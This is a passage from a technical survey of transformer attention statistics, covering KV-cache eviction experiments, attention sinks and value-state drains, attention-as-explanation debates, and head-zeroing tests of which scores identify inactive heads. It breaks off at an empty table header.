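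Ren and Zhu (2024), in *On the Efficacy of Eviction Policy for Key-Value Constrained Generative Language Model*, make a simpler correction by dividing each sum by the number of queries that can attend to the position. Under uniform attention, this shrinks the gap between the first and last positions from a factor of 22 to 2.7, as the last row of the table shows. A gap remains because early queries have fewer positions to attend to, so each position gets more of their attention.

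The same division can also make the average too high for the last few tokens, because many heads attend mostly to nearby positions and only nearby queries can see those tokens. *When Does Value-Aware KV Eviction Help?* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) derives this for attention that fades with distance. No single formula suits every head, so an engineer with many logged sequences could instead divide by the head's own average column sum at each position. The last positions would still be noisy because very few queries contribute to their sums.

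Gu and colleagues avoid the unequal counts by adding up only the weights from the most recent queries, so that every position before them has the same number of terms. With 32 queries in a sequence of 8,192 tokens, this also reduces the number of weights to add up per head from 33.6 million to about 262,000. However, a value that only queries in the middle of the text attend to will appear unused.

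### One matrix behind every value

A low column sum means that one position in one text receives little attention. It does not imply a dead parameter, because all positions share the value matrix and the other positions still contribute to its training.

In many recent models, several query heads share one set of keys and values. *SelKV* (2026), a method for compressing stored values, averages the scores of the query heads in each group before ranking positions. A training monitor would have to pool these scores too, since a value that gets little attention from one query head can get a lot from another in the group.

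Column sums also cannot identify a head that does nothing. Each query's attention weights sum to 1, so the column sums in a sequence always average 1, even if all the value vectors are zero. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues used the norm of each head's output and consistently found inactive heads that scores based only on attention weights had missed.

### Deleting little-used entries from the cache

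Nobody seems to have logged column sums during training and then removed the low-scoring values to see what happened. The nearest experiments come from inference, when a trained model generates text one token at a time. Each new query attends to all the earlier positions, so the software stores their keys and values in a key-value cache to avoid computing them again. Because the cache grows with the text, many researchers have proposed eviction rules that delete entries. Deleting the entries with the lowest accumulated attention directly tests whether the model can do without little-used positions.

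Deleting an entry differs from setting its value to zero, because the key disappears as well and the remaining weights grow until they sum to one again. If a position has weight α and value v, and the head's output is o, deletion changes the output by

α/(1 − α) · (o − v)

*CAOTE* (2025) ranks entries by the size of this change. For the query at position 3 in "the cat sat", it gives a different order from the weight alone, and a different one again from the weight multiplied by the value norm:

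| | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weight | 0.67 | 0.09 | 0.24 |
| Weight × value norm (change if the value becomes zero) | 0.33 | 0.45 | 0.24 |
| Change if the entry disappears | 0.99 | 0.40 | 0.16 |

Position 1 has a short value vector, but removing the position triples the attention on the other two. An eviction experiment therefore tests the whole entry, including the share of attention it takes, while the definition of a dead value concerns only the value vector.

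The best-known rule of this kind is H2O, short for "heavy-hitter oracle", from Zhang, Sheng and colleagues (2023), in *H2O*. It splits a fixed budget evenly between the most recent positions and the positions with the highest accumulated attention. They tested it on models from 6.7 to 175 billion parameters. These are their accuracies in percent for OPT-30B, a 30-billion-parameter model, with 20% of the cache:

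| Task | Full cache | Recent positions only | With high-attention positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| COPA | 85.0 | 48.0 | 84.0 |
| OpenBookQA | 43.2 | 25.2 | 43.0 |
| PIQA | 78.5 | 55.8 | 78.5 |
| Winogrande | 70.2 | 49.2 | 69.1 |

OpenBookQA has four answer choices per question and the other tasks have two, so the model with only recent positions scored close to chance. When it kept the high-attention positions, it performed nearly as well as with the full cache. Most positions with low column sums were evidently unnecessary for these tasks.

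That comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of accumulated attention, because a cache of only recent positions also loses the first few tokens. These tend to be attention sinks, and deleting a sink shifts attention everywhere else. A fairer baseline keeps the first tokens as well as the recent ones. *Attention Score is not All You Need for Token Importance Indicator* (Guo, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2024) tests that baseline on LongBench, a collection of long-text tasks, with half the cache kept. For LLaMA2-7B-chat, the 16 task scores average 32.7 with the full cache, 30.0 with the first and most recent tokens, and 31.8 with H2O, so accumulated attention still helps, but only by 1.8 points.

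Guo and colleagues proposed multiplying the accumulated attention by the norm of the value vector, using the sum of its absolute entries because this worked better than the usual Euclidean length. This method beat plain H2O on 12 of the 16 tasks and raised the average score to 32.2. It also beat H2O on 12 tasks with Vicuna-7B, with some large gains, such as from 79.1 to 86.6 on one task whose prompts contain worked examples. They had to exempt the first tokens by hand because sinks have very short value vectors. The product therefore ranks sinks low, but the model gets much worse without them.

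### Later cache studies

Zhang, Liang and colleagues show how much the position bias can lower benchmark scores. With only 5% of the cache kept, ranking by raw column sums gave an average LongBench score of 7.2 across three models, compared with 35.6 for the full cache. Correcting for the number of queries that could attend to each position raised the score to 25.8, so the mask caused most of the loss. Using only the attention from queries near the end of the prompt raised the score to 33.2.

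Unlike a training monitor, an eviction rule must also predict which positions later queries will need. Shi and Gu (2026), in *Trust the Mass*, separate this prediction from the choice of what to keep for a known query. They took 220,656 rows of attention weights from eight models and searched for the best small set of positions to keep in each row. Keeping the largest weights was nearly optimal. In the median case, the best set they found closed only 2 to 5% of the gap that this left to the full output. H2O and similar rules did worse because they chose different positions from those the query weighted most. In one retrieval test, compressing the document before the question arrived lowered accuracy by 87.6 points.

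During training, all the queries in a sequence are available, so none have to be guessed. But Shi and Gu's result applies to single queries, and a column sum combines many. When Shi and Gu had a small group of queries share one set of positions, the error per query was typically 14 to 38% above the best achievable. Combining thousands of queries for which different positions matter could increase the error further.

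*The Pitfalls of KV Cache Compression* (2025) reports that when a prompt contains several instructions, eviction rules delete far more from some than from others, and the model then follows the instructions that lost more much less well. The average score can still be good, so this failure can go unnoticed.

The closest comparison between accumulated attention and measured importance is in *EpiKV* (Kolawole and Smith, 2026). They took correctly solved mathematics problems, overwrote one stretch of 32 tokens at a time in the model's written reasoning, and had the model produce the answer again. A stretch counted as important if the answer changed. Accumulated attention tracked this importance less closely than a simple alternative, the size of the change in the residual stream from one token to the next in certain layers. But the test measures how much a whole stretch matters to the whole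 network, so it can't show whether a column sum is accurate for one head.

H2O's accuracy in the same study depended strongly on the budget. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model solved 69.9% without eviction. With H2O, it solved 56.6% on a budget of 512 entries, 66.7% on 1,024 and 71.9% on 2,048. Most of the extra errors under tight budgets occurred because the model fell into a loop and never finished its answer. Keeping the positions that recent queries attended to prevented many of these loops. Discarding positions with low accumulated attention can thus be harmless up to a point, but discarding more of them can greatly reduce accuracy.

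*Hold Onto That Thought* (Liu, Palnitkar and colleagues, 2025) reports results more favourable to attention-based rules. On reasoning models, H2O and a rule based on recent attention did best among the methods compared on eight benchmarks. With a cache of 128 entries, an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model scored 37% on school mathematics problems under H2O and 72% under the recent-attention rule, similar to its 70% with a full cache. For a model without special training in reasoning, no rule was best in every test.

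Adding value norms has brought smaller gains than the differences in norm would suggest. *KVCompose* (2025) reports value norms that vary by a factor of up to about 100, yet found attention alone reliable enough for ranking. Zhang, Liang and colleagues took an existing rule and changed only its ranking score, from attention to an estimate of how much the output would change, then compared the two scores in 96 combinations of task, model and budget. Where the full cache had beaten plain attention, the new score helped in 72.6% of combinations, by 0.54 points on average. In the others, plain attention already did at least as well as the full cache, which left little for the value vectors to improve, and the new score helped in only 32.4% and lowered the average by 0.44 points.

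Kim and Park (2026), in *Global Importance Estimation for KV Cache Eviction*, point out another problem with direct attention. A token can have wide influence but a low column sum if a second token copies information from it and many later queries attend to the second token instead. Kim and Park follow such chains with a version of PageRank, the algorithm that ranks web pages by the links they receive, and multiply the result by the value norm. With 90% of the cache deleted, Llama-3.1-8B averaged 36.9 on LongBench with this method and 33.2 with a common rule based on recent attention. On Gemma-3-12B the advantage disappeared, and a rule that uses only the last token's attention did best. A weakness of the method is that it follows each chain within a single layer's attention map, whereas in the network the second link can only occur in a later layer, where the attention may be different.

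These experiments make it plausible that a position with a low corrected column sum and an ordinary value norm can be removed from a trained head with little harm. They provide no evidence about learning, since none of the studies tracked column sums while a model was learning or failing to learn, and a value that can be discarded after training may still have helped train the value matrix.

### Weight times norm as a measure of contribution

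Interpretability researchers used value norms before the cache studies did. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020) argued in *Attention is Not Only a Weight* that maps of attention weights omit the value vectors, which the weights multiply to produce a head's output. They multiplied each weight by its output-projected value vector and measured the length of the result. In BERT, an earlier transformer that reads a whole text at once, heads seemed to attend heavily to the special tokens that mark the boundaries of a text, but the value vectors there were so short that these tokens contributed little. BERT also gave shorter vectors to very frequent words. In a translation model, the lengths of the weighted vectors matched source words with their translations better than the weights alone did.

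Multiplying a column sum by the value norm gives the same measure, summed over queries. This corrects the most obvious error in using column sums alone, which is counting attention to a near-zero vector as use, but it still ignores direction. If a query splits its attention equally between values of (3, 0) and (−3, 0), each contributes a vector of length 1.5, but the two cancel and the output is zero.

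The compatibility bᵢⱼ takes direction into account. Setting value j to zero changes the loss of query i by about −αᵢⱼbᵢⱼ, so even a large contribution has almost no effect on the loss if it is at right angles to the error signal. This is a first-order estimate and may miss how later layers respond. A follow-up paper, *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models* (Kobayashi et al., 2021), found that once the residual stream was included, mixing information between positions affected a token's vector less than the attention maps alone suggested.

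### The dispute over attention as explanation

Researchers disputed whether attention weights can explain a prediction before large language models became common. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, studied recurrent networks (which read a text word by word) with one attention layer on top, trained for tasks such as classifying film reviews. They argued that if the weights explain a prediction, the weights should agree with other measures of importance, and different weights should give a different prediction. The weights agreed only weakly with gradients and with the effect of leaving out single words. For many texts, Jain and Wallace could also find a very different set of weights that left the prediction almost unchanged. In one negative review, the model attended to the word "waste", but shifting its attention to neutral words did not change the classification.

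In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) objected that Jain and Wallace had searched for new weights separately for each text while keeping the rest of the network fixed. No trained model had produced those weights, so finding them didn't show that the model could just as well have used them. Wiegreffe and Pinter instead trained whole models to make the same predictions with different attention. They also gave the original model's attention weights to a simpler network that processed each word without its context. These weights helped that network more than uniform or adversarial ones did, which suggests that they contained information about which words mattered. On some datasets, though, a model with fixed uniform attention did about as well as the original, so there was little for the learned weights to explain.

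Much of the disagreement is about what an explanation must do. Jain and Wallace's results count against treating attention weights as the only true explanation of a prediction. Wiegreffe and Pinter defend a weaker use, in which the weights offer one plausible explanation that a researcher has to test in each model. Detecting dead values requires only the still weaker assumption that removing a value that receives little attention rarely matters. The cache experiments support this assumption for many positions, but there are exceptions, such as instructions that a model stops following once their values are discarded.

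### Different weights, same output

In *On Identifiability in Transformers*, Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2020) explained mathematically why very different attention weights can produce the same output. Suppose the values at three positions are the single numbers 1, 2 and 3. Weights of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1 give an output of 2, and so do weights of 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4. Everything after the head is identical in both cases, even though the middle position's weight has fallen from 80% to 20% of the total.

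A head's output has as many entries as a value vector, and each entry puts one condition on the attention weights. With 1,024 positions and values of 64 entries, at least 1,024 − 64 = 960 independent changes to the weights leave the output the same. Requiring the weights to still sum to one removes at most one of these changes, leaving at least 959. Under the causal mask, this number applies to the last query. Query i can attend to only i positions and has at least i − 65 such changes, so the first 65 queries may have none. In a long sequence, most queries have hundreds, and all of them can alter the column sums without affecting the output.

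Brunner and colleagues suggested removing the part of the attention weights that has no effect on the output and studying the rest, which they called effective attention. Sun and Marasović (2021), in *Effective Attention Sheds Light On Interpretability*, found that effective attention in BERT depended less on the boundary tokens than the raw weights did. But effective attention values can be negative, so they can't be read as shares, and computing them takes a matrix decomposition for every head and sequence.

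One answer to the identifiability argument is that a head's weights can't take arbitrary values. They must be positive, which leaves little room for change when nearly all of a query's attention is on one position and no mixture of other values can replace the value there. They must also come from queries and keys. Bhardwaj, Majumder and colleagues (2021), in *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification*, showed that this second restriction makes the weights more identifiable than Brunner and colleagues had thought, though still not always unique. If the keys stay fixed and a query has 64 entries, changing the query can vary the weights in at most 64 independent ways, however long the text. It therefore can't move the weights along most of the 959 free directions.

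Sets of attention weights that give the same output can also lead to different updates to the values during training. In the example with three values, both sets of weights give the same output and the same upstream gradient, but the middle value receives 80% of that gradient in one case and 20% in the other.

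## Small value norms in healthy models: attention sinks and value-state drains

In many heads of trained language models, most of the attention goes to the first token, whatever that token is. Researchers call this position an attention sink. Its value vector usually has a much smaller norm than the others in the same head, a pattern known as a value-state drain.

The causal mask explains only a small part of the sink. Suppose each of 1,000 queries gives 90% of its attention to the first position. That position's column sum is then about 900, roughly 120 times what uniform attention under the mask would produce, while the other positions average about 0.1. If the first value vector has a length of 0.01 and the others have a length of 1, the first position adds only 0.009 to each output, and the others together can add up to 0.1. The position with the largest column sum can therefore have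 the least informative value. Under the diagnostics that Agarwal and colleagues proposed, this position would count as the most important in the sequence by its column sum, and its value norm would count as vanishing. They list vanishing value norms as a sign of instability, but this pattern is common in models that work well.

*Active-Dormant Attention Heads* (Guo, Pai and colleagues, 2024) first reproduces sinks and drains in a very small model, then explains how they develop together.

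### A task that needs attention only sometimes

Guo and colleagues designed an artificial task called Bigram-Backcopy. It uses 64 characters, and every sequence opens with a special start token. The next character normally depends only on the current one, with probabilities estimated from a small collection of Shakespeare's text. But after any of the three trigger characters, "t", "e" and the space, the next character is a copy of the one before the trigger, so "rt" is always followed by "r".

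The experiment used a one-layer transformer with one attention head and one feed-forward layer. The feed-forward layer receives only the current character, which is enough for ordinary predictions. Copying requires an earlier character, which only the head can bring in. The trained model showed this same division. Setting the head's output to zero did not change the loss on ordinary characters, but it made the loss on copying worse than random guessing. Setting the feed-forward layer to zero made ordinary predictions almost random, while copying stayed well above chance.

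At a trigger, the head attended to the preceding character. At the other 61 characters, it attended mostly to the start token, whose value vector had the smallest norm in the sequence. Guo and colleagues call the head active in the first case and dormant in the second. Attention weights must sum to one, so a dormant head can't attend to nothing, but it can produce almost no output by attending to a position whose value vector is close to zero.

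The loss on both parts of the task came close to its minimum within 1,000 steps. Attention on the start token began to rise as the model learned to copy, and it kept rising after the loss settled, while the start token's value norm kept falling. The gap between the start token's score and the average of the others grew roughly with the logarithm of the step number from step 1,000 to 10,000. It then grew faster and levelled off only around step 100,000. Two of the logged statistics therefore drifted toward extreme values for tens of thousands of steps in a healthy run.

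### Why the score rises and the value shrinks

Guo and colleagues explain this drift with a theorem about a simplified version of the model. They assume that the feed-forward layer already predicts ordinary characters perfectly, so any change the head makes to those predictions is an error. They also fix the values of the other characters and let only the start token's scores and value change.

Suppose first that the start token's value is fixed and all its entries are equal. In the simplified model, the head's output is added directly to the scores of the 64 possible next characters, and adding the same number to every score doesn't change the predicted probabilities. Attention to the start token is therefore harmless, while attention to any other position makes the predictions worse.

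Let ε be the share of attention that still goes to other positions. The unwanted output is proportional to ε, and so is the error signal it causes. The score gradient contains a second factor of ε, because the start token's compatibility differs from the query's mean by only ε times the gap between the start token and the rest. The start token's score *s* therefore grows at a rate proportional to ε². Once ε is small, it is proportional to e⁻ˢ, which gives

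ds/dt ∝ e⁻²ˢ, and therefore s(t) ≈ ½ log t

The score keeps growing as training continues, but more and more slowly. Training ten times as long adds about 1.15 to the score and divides the attention on other positions by about 3.2.

If the scores are fixed and the start token's value can change, training removes the differences between the value's entries, because they would alter the predictions. This leaves the average of the entries plus a small correction that cancels whatever the other positions still contribute. If the 64 entries start out random, the average alone gives a vector about an eighth of the initial length. If 10% of the attention goes to other values whose average has a length of 2, the correction must have a length of 0.1 × 2/0.9 = 0.22. If only 1% goes there, 0.02 is enough.

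Guo and colleagues combine the two halves into a cycle they call mutual reinforcement. A harmless value attracts more attention, and the extra attention pushes that value closer to having no effect. The cycle settles when all ordinary characters have large and nearly identical scores with the start token.

The theorem proves somewhat less than this, because each half holds fixed the quantity that the other half changes. When both can change, the theorem shows that states with little attention on the start token can be just as stable and have an equally low loss. The evidence that training still ends with a strong sink is experimental. The first half also requires a value vector with no effect on the predictions, but that vector need not be short. In the simplified model, a long vector with equal entries would work equally well.

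In a later gradient analysis, *Value-State Gated Attention for Mitigating Extreme-Token Phenomena in Transformers* (2025), Bu, Zhong and colleagues note that a value vector with nearly all of a query's attention also gets nearly all of that query's error signal. They conclude that the optimizer pushes the norm of the sink's value vector toward zero. A large gradient alone doesn't show this, because it can lengthen a vector as easily as shorten it. The vector shrinks only if lengthening it would raise the loss, so the argument depends on the assumption that the head has nothing useful to add for most queries.

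### Attention that need not sum to one

If the sum-to-one rule causes the cycle, removing the rule should prevent it. Guo and colleagues replaced softmax with ReLU, which sets negative scores to zero and leaves positive ones unchanged, so a head can give every position a weight of zero. The new model reached the best possible loss on both parts of the task after about 200 steps. Attention on the start token stayed at zero throughout, and its value did not shrink.

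This control doesn't show whether a softmax model could also solve such a task without a sink. *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (Ran-Milo, 2026) proves that it can't for a similar task, in which each sequence contains one trigger token. At the trigger, the model must output the average of the tokens so far, excluding the start token. It must output zero everywhere else.

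Suppose a single softmax head gives noticeable attention to an ordinary token at a position where the output must be zero. The value matrix would then have to map that token to near zero. But at the trigger, the head must output an average that includes the same token, and it can't reproduce the token's contribution from a value near zero. Nearly all the attention at non-trigger positions must therefore go to the start token, whose content the average doesn't include. Ran-Milo also constructs a ReLU head that solves the task perfectly with no attention on the start token.

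For several layers, the theorem guarantees only that at least one layer has a sink at one position. It also applies only to stacks of attention layers without feed-forward layers, so it doesn't prove that every sink in a language model is unavoidable. But it shows that a sink can be part of a correct solution, not just a side effect of training.

### The same pattern in language models

Guo and colleagues looked for the same development in a large model, OLMo-7B, whose developers published checkpoints from throughout its training. They fed each checkpoint the text "Summer is warm. Winter is cold." and examined layer 24. The first token and the period became sinks, and their combined share of attention rose quickly and then stayed between 90 and 100%. The value norms of all tokens shrank early, but those of the sinks fell much further, mostly between steps 10,000 and 100,000. The sink's score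 advantage grew over the same period.

This fits the small model, but the evidence comes from one layer and two short sentences. Guo and colleagues consider the evidence for logarithmic growth in language models inconclusive.

Other studies find different timing. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) reports that sinks appeared around step 1,000 of Pythia 410M's 143,000 training steps and persisted. *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (Fu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026), which draws on models trained for the study, suggests that the value shrinks first and the attention follows, but adds that the two can develop together. In OLMo, attention had largely settled while the value norms were still falling. A monitor therefore can't use the order of these changes to judge whether a model is healthy.

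Guo and colleagues also found heads in trained models that switch between the two states. One head in layer 16 of Llama 2-7B attends almost entirely to the first token on Wikipedia text but has varied attention patterns on computer code from GitHub. When they set its output to zero, the loss rose substantially on code but barely changed on Wikipedia. An engineer who logged this head only on prose would see a permanent sink and might conclude that the head was useless.

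The switch can also happen within a single sequence. Li (2026), in *Transient Reserves, Sink Dampers, and the Failure of Eigenvalue Reasoning*, studied induction heads, which attend to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token. On ordinary text, these heads in GPT-2, Pythia-410M and Llama-3-8B attended mainly to the first token. Three strongly dormant heads in GPT-2 placed between 79 and 97% of their attention there. Li then gave the models a random string of tokens followed by an exact repeat. The heads stayed dormant during the first copy, but during the second, between 84 and 93% of their attention moved to the matching place in the first. A column sum over the whole sequence would combine the two states, so it would not show how the heads behave in either one.

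### Setting the sink's value to zero

If a sink's value really contributes nothing, replacing it with zero should make no difference. Fu and colleagues tested this on two language models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B, by overwriting the first token's value in the key-value cache. Its key stayed in place, so the attention weights did not change directly. In one version they did this in every head, and in the other only in heads that gave the first token more than 75% of their attention on average. These are some of the scores, in percent:

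| | No change | All heads | Heads above 75% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, average of nine benchmarks | 70.36 | 64.10 | 70.38 |
| Qwen3-8B, general knowledge (MMLU) | 75.42 | 50.27 | 75.46 |
| Qwen3-8B, everyday situations (HellaSwag) | 74.97 | 61.02 | 76.32 |
| Qwen3-8B, school mathematics (GSM8K) | 87.64 | 87.57 | 87.87 |
| Qwen3-14B, average of nine benchmarks | 66.91 | 65.90 | 67.09 |

Zeroing the first token's value in the strong sink heads did not reduce performance on average. Zeroing it in all heads lowered the smaller model's MMLU score by 25 points, a drop that is hard to call negligible, though Fu and colleagues do. Most of that drop must come from heads below the threshold, where the first token's value evidently matters to performance. Whether a first token is an empty sink therefore has to be checked separately for each head.

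Fu and colleagues show that when a sink's value vector is zero, the head's output is (1 − *a*) times the average it would produce from the other positions alone, where *a* is the weight the query gives the sink. At *a* = 0.95, the output is 5% of that average. Because *a* depends on the query, the sink can scale the head's output by a different amount at each position.

This is why the cache methods described earlier had to keep the first tokens. In the same example, deleting the whole entry would raise the remaining tokens' total attention weight to 100% and make the head's output 20 times larger.

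The sink's weight is also much easier to log than a full set of column sums. FlashAttention already computes the logarithm of each query's softmax denominator. Combining this with the query's score for the first key gives the weight on the first token, without storing the attention matrix. Fu and colleagues used this approach for an extra training objective and report that it added less than 2% to training time.

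### Sinks whose values do carry something

Attention maps alone can't distinguish an empty sink from a position whose value many queries use. *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) reports both kinds in vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches. In the first kind, which the paper calls a no-op ("no operation"), the sink's value is less than a fifth of the usual length. In the second, called a broadcast, the value has a normal length and the head adds nearly the same vector to every position.

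They also prove that a strong no-op sink must have a short value, because the other values get too little attention to cancel a long one. If each query that uses the sink gives it at least 1 − ε of its attention, the head's output has length at most δ, and no value is longer than V, then the sink's value has length at most (δ + εV)/(1 − ε). For example, if the sink gets 99% of the attention, the output is zero, and the other values have length 2, the limit is about 0.02.

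Fesser and colleagues then tested whether the two kinds of sink behave differently. For no-op sinks, setting the value to zero or replacing it with a sink value from another image had little effect on the model's final representation of the image. Inserting an ordinary value, or removing the attention to the sink, changed the representation much more. For broadcast sinks, setting the value to zero changed the representation substantially, but replacing it with a sink value from another image changed it much less. This suggests that these heads mostly add a fixed vector and carry little information about the particular image.

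Vision transformers have no causal mask, so the proportions may differ in language models. But the loss of accuracy in Qwen3-8B also suggests that some first-token values are not empty.

### Telling a dormant head from a fault

A vanishing value norm at a sink could be a learned way of doing nothing, but a fault could also shorten value vectors. The first check is how many positions are affected. Fu and colleagues track the first token's value norm divided by the average norm of the other tokens in the same head. A learned drain lowers this ratio, whereas a shrinking value matrix would lower all the norms and leave the ratio about the same. Even a general fall doesn't prove there is a fault, since all the value norms in OLMo's layer 24 shrank early in training.

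Gradients help distinguish a drained value from a dead one, because a sink's value receives error signals from many queries and a dead value does not. Chen, Lin and Yao (2026) confirmed this for sinks in *Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks*, using models with 0.1 to 9 billion parameters. They measured the gradient at each position of the attention layer's input. The gradient at the first token was typically 10 to 100 times the average over the next 31 positions, and the value path contributed the largest part of the excess.

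They also give a lower bound for this effect. If the queries' error signals share a mean μ, the mean squared length of the sink's value gradient is at least the square of the column sum times the squared length of μ. If the signals have no common direction, the bound is zero. A high column sum, a short value and a strong value gradient together therefore suggest a drain that training is maintaining. A short value with little attention and little gradient is more likely to be dead.

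An engineer can also run the head on different kinds of text. If the head is dormant on prose but active on code, it is doing something useful. If it is never active, the engineer has to switch it off to find out whether the model needs it. Zeroing the sink's value vector is a more direct test, with inserting a vector of ordinary norm as a control. If zeroing does no harm but the ordinary vector does, the small norm is part of how the head works. A growing score at the sink doesn't separate the two cases, because scores grow at healthy sinks too.

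Nobody has checked these signs in a training run that failed. The experiments show that a small value norm at a sink is compatible with good performance, so an alarm for small norms needs to exclude sinks or judge them separately. They don't show that a sink will look normal when something else in the head goes wrong.

### Gating, and the case that sinks are harmful

Bu and colleagues regard the cycle of sinks and drains as a defect in its own right. Their remedy is to multiply each value by a gate, a number between 0 and 1 that the model computes from the value itself:

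gⱼ = σ(vⱼ · w)

Here *w* is a learned vector and σ is the sigmoid function, which maps any number to between 0 and 1. When the gate is nearly closed, the position contributes almost nothing even if it gets all the attention. Very little gradient then reaches the value, so the pressure to shrink it disappears. The formula has no constant term, so a value of zero gives a gate of exactly one half, and the gate can close only if the value's norm stays reasonably large.

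On Bigram-Backcopy, the gated model learned the task as well as the standard one. Its attention was more evenly spread, and the norm of the start token's value stayed similar to those of the other tokens' values. An older design, which computes the gate from the head's input, weakened the attention sink and the value-state drain but did not remove them.

The practical case against sinks is strongest for quantization, which stores a model's numbers with fewer bits to save memory. Sinks usually occur together with massive activations, a few extremely large entries in the first token's residual stream. If eight bits have to cover such a wide range, little precision remains for ordinary numbers. Bu and colleagues measured perplexity, a score that is lower when a model predicts text better, before and after conversion to eight bits:

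| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| BERT, standard | 4.52 | 617.32 |
| BERT, gated values | 4.52 | 4.64 |
| OPT-125m, standard | 15.95 | 43.78 |
| OPT-125m, gated values | 15.49 | 16.42 |

The gate made little difference at full precision but almost completely prevented the damage from quantization. Giving the models extra tokens to serve as sinks made the damage worse.

The sinks themselves may not cause this damage. Chen and colleagues changed the value path so that very short values pass back much less gradient. The sinks remained, but the massive activations became much smaller. The same happened in a control that changed only the gradients, not the head's output formula. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) likewise reports that sinks and massive activations can be controlled separately, and attributes their frequent coexistence to standard normalization and training recipes.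 Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues suppressed the massive activations in trained models, which eliminated the sinks in Llama-3-8B but not in Pythia 410M.

Fu and colleagues make a broader case, that sinks limit what a head can represent. To give the first token a high score, the queries have to point in similar directions, close to its key, while the other keys have to stay away from it. This leaves less room for fine distinctions between tokens. They trained models of three sizes with standard attention, with a head-wise gate on the output, and with a learned extra term in the softmax denominator that absorbs attention but has no value. The average benchmark scores, in percent, were:

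| | 0.6 billion parameters | 1 billion | 2 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard attention | 39.54 | 42.59 | 45.46 |
| Extra softmax term | 40.31 | 43.27 | 46.35 |
| Gated output | 40.43 | 42.69 | 46.30 |

The alternatives do better at every size, but by less than one point. Fu and colleagues also attribute "head collapse", in which a few heads contribute most of the output, to sinks. But they found the same imbalance in gated models, where it developed even earlier in training, so sinks can't be the only cause.

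Gates also change the column sums and value norms to expect in a healthy model. In *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* (2026), adding a gate after the attention calculation in a Pythia-410M architecture kept first-token attention low throughout training, while the standard version developed a strong sink. A baseline for either statistic from one design is therefore misleading for the other.

Removing one kind of sink can also make another kind more common. When Fesser and colleagues added gates to a vision transformer, the number of no-op sinks fell from 0.25 per image to zero, while the number of broadcast sinks rose from 0.09 to 3.80. Accuracy on ImageNet, a standard image-classification test, changed only from 60.2% to 61.0%. The total number of sinks rose more than tenfold, but a monitor that checked only for vanishing value norms would have detected none, because the new sinks had values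 of normal length.

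## Removing heads to test which statistics find inactive ones

The most direct test of whether a model needs an attention head is to set the head's output to zero and see whether the model gets worse. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues ran this test on 14 trained language models, using twelve statistics to choose the heads. Their results can be used to compare first-token attention, value norms and the length of the head's output, which Agarwal and colleagues did not propose as a statistic.

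### Twelve scores

Each of the six basic scores is a single number for one head on a given text. The last column shows the scores for the head in the earlier "the cat sat" example.

| Score | Calculation | Suggests inactivity if | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-token attention | Average weight that queries give to position 1 | High | 0.80 |
| Entropy | Average spread of each query's weights | Low | 0.47 |
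| First-token value norm | Length of the first value vector | Low | 0.50 |
| Average value norm | Average length of all value vectors | Low | 2.17 |
| Last-token output norm | Length of the head's output at the last position | Low | 0.99 |
| Average output norm | Average length of the output over all positions | Low | 1.07 |

First-token attention is the first position's column sum divided by the number of queries, here 2.40/3. The entropy of query i's weights is −Σⱼ αᵢⱼ ln αᵢⱼ, which is zero when one position gets all the attention. Low entropy can indicate a sink at any position, but a head that copies a name from one earlier position also has low entropy. The last-token score suits multiple-choice tests, where the model's answer comes from the final position.

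The other six scores are layer-normalized versions of these. Each divides a head's score by the average over all heads in its layer. If a head's average output norm is 0.2 and the layer's average is 2, the normalized score is 0.1. One threshold can then apply to the whole model, even though norms differ greatly between layers.

A head's output can be small because the head attends to a sink whose value vector has a small norm, attends to several such positions, or attends to positions with larger value vectors that cancel out. First-token attention detects only the first case, and only if the sink is the first token. The output norm detects all three.

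### Zeroing the flagged heads

The main test was MMLU, which has 14,042 four-choice questions. The models came from the Llama, OLMo-2 and Qwen2.5 families and had between 0.5 and 14 billion parameters. For each score, Sandoval-Segura and colleagues chose a series of thresholds meant to flag up to 30% of the heads. They recalculated the scores on every forward pass and zeroed the outputs of the flagged heads, so the zeroed heads could differ between questions. As a control, they zeroed heads at random.

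They then found the largest share of heads that each score could remove while accuracy stayed within 1% of the original. They repeated the test on PIQA, which asks about everyday physical situations. These are some of the results, in percent of heads:

| | MMLU: first-token attention | MMLU: best other score | PIQA: first-token attention | PIQA: best other score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8.56 | 17.11 | 0.00 | 17.85 |
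| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.01 | 10.97 | 31.30 | 25.39 |
| OLMo-2-7B-Instruct | 1.46 | 19.54 | 2.54 | 26.83 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.13 | 5.76 | 2.84 | 11.45 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 11.04 | 9.88 | 0.00 | 26.12 |
| Average of all 14 models | 4.61 | 12.18 | 10.01 | 21.38 |

On MMLU, the best of the other scores removed 12.18% of heads on average, while first-token attention removed 4.61%. This overstates the gap somewhat, because the 12.18% uses whichever of eleven scores did best on each model, while an engineer would have to pick one in advance. The normalized average output norm would be a good choice, because it came first for 8 models and in the top three for 13 in a ranking based on accuracy over the whole range of thresholds.

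The scores also select different heads. With thresholds set to flag about 10% of the heads in Llama-3.1-8B, the last-token and average output norms had the greatest overlap of any two scores, at 0.58. Overlap is the number of heads that both scores flag divided by the number that at least one flags, so two sets of 100 heads with an overlap of 0.58 share about 73. No score shared more than 19% of its selections with first-token attention, except the normalized version of first-token attention itself. Two random selections of this size would share about 10%.

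### Thresholds that depend on the text

Sandoval-Segura and colleagues also looked for thresholds that would flag 15% of the heads in OLMo-2-7B-Instruct on three datasets. The third, WinoGrande, tests whether a model can tell what a pronoun refers to.

| | MMLU | PIQA | WinoGrande |
|---|---|---|---|
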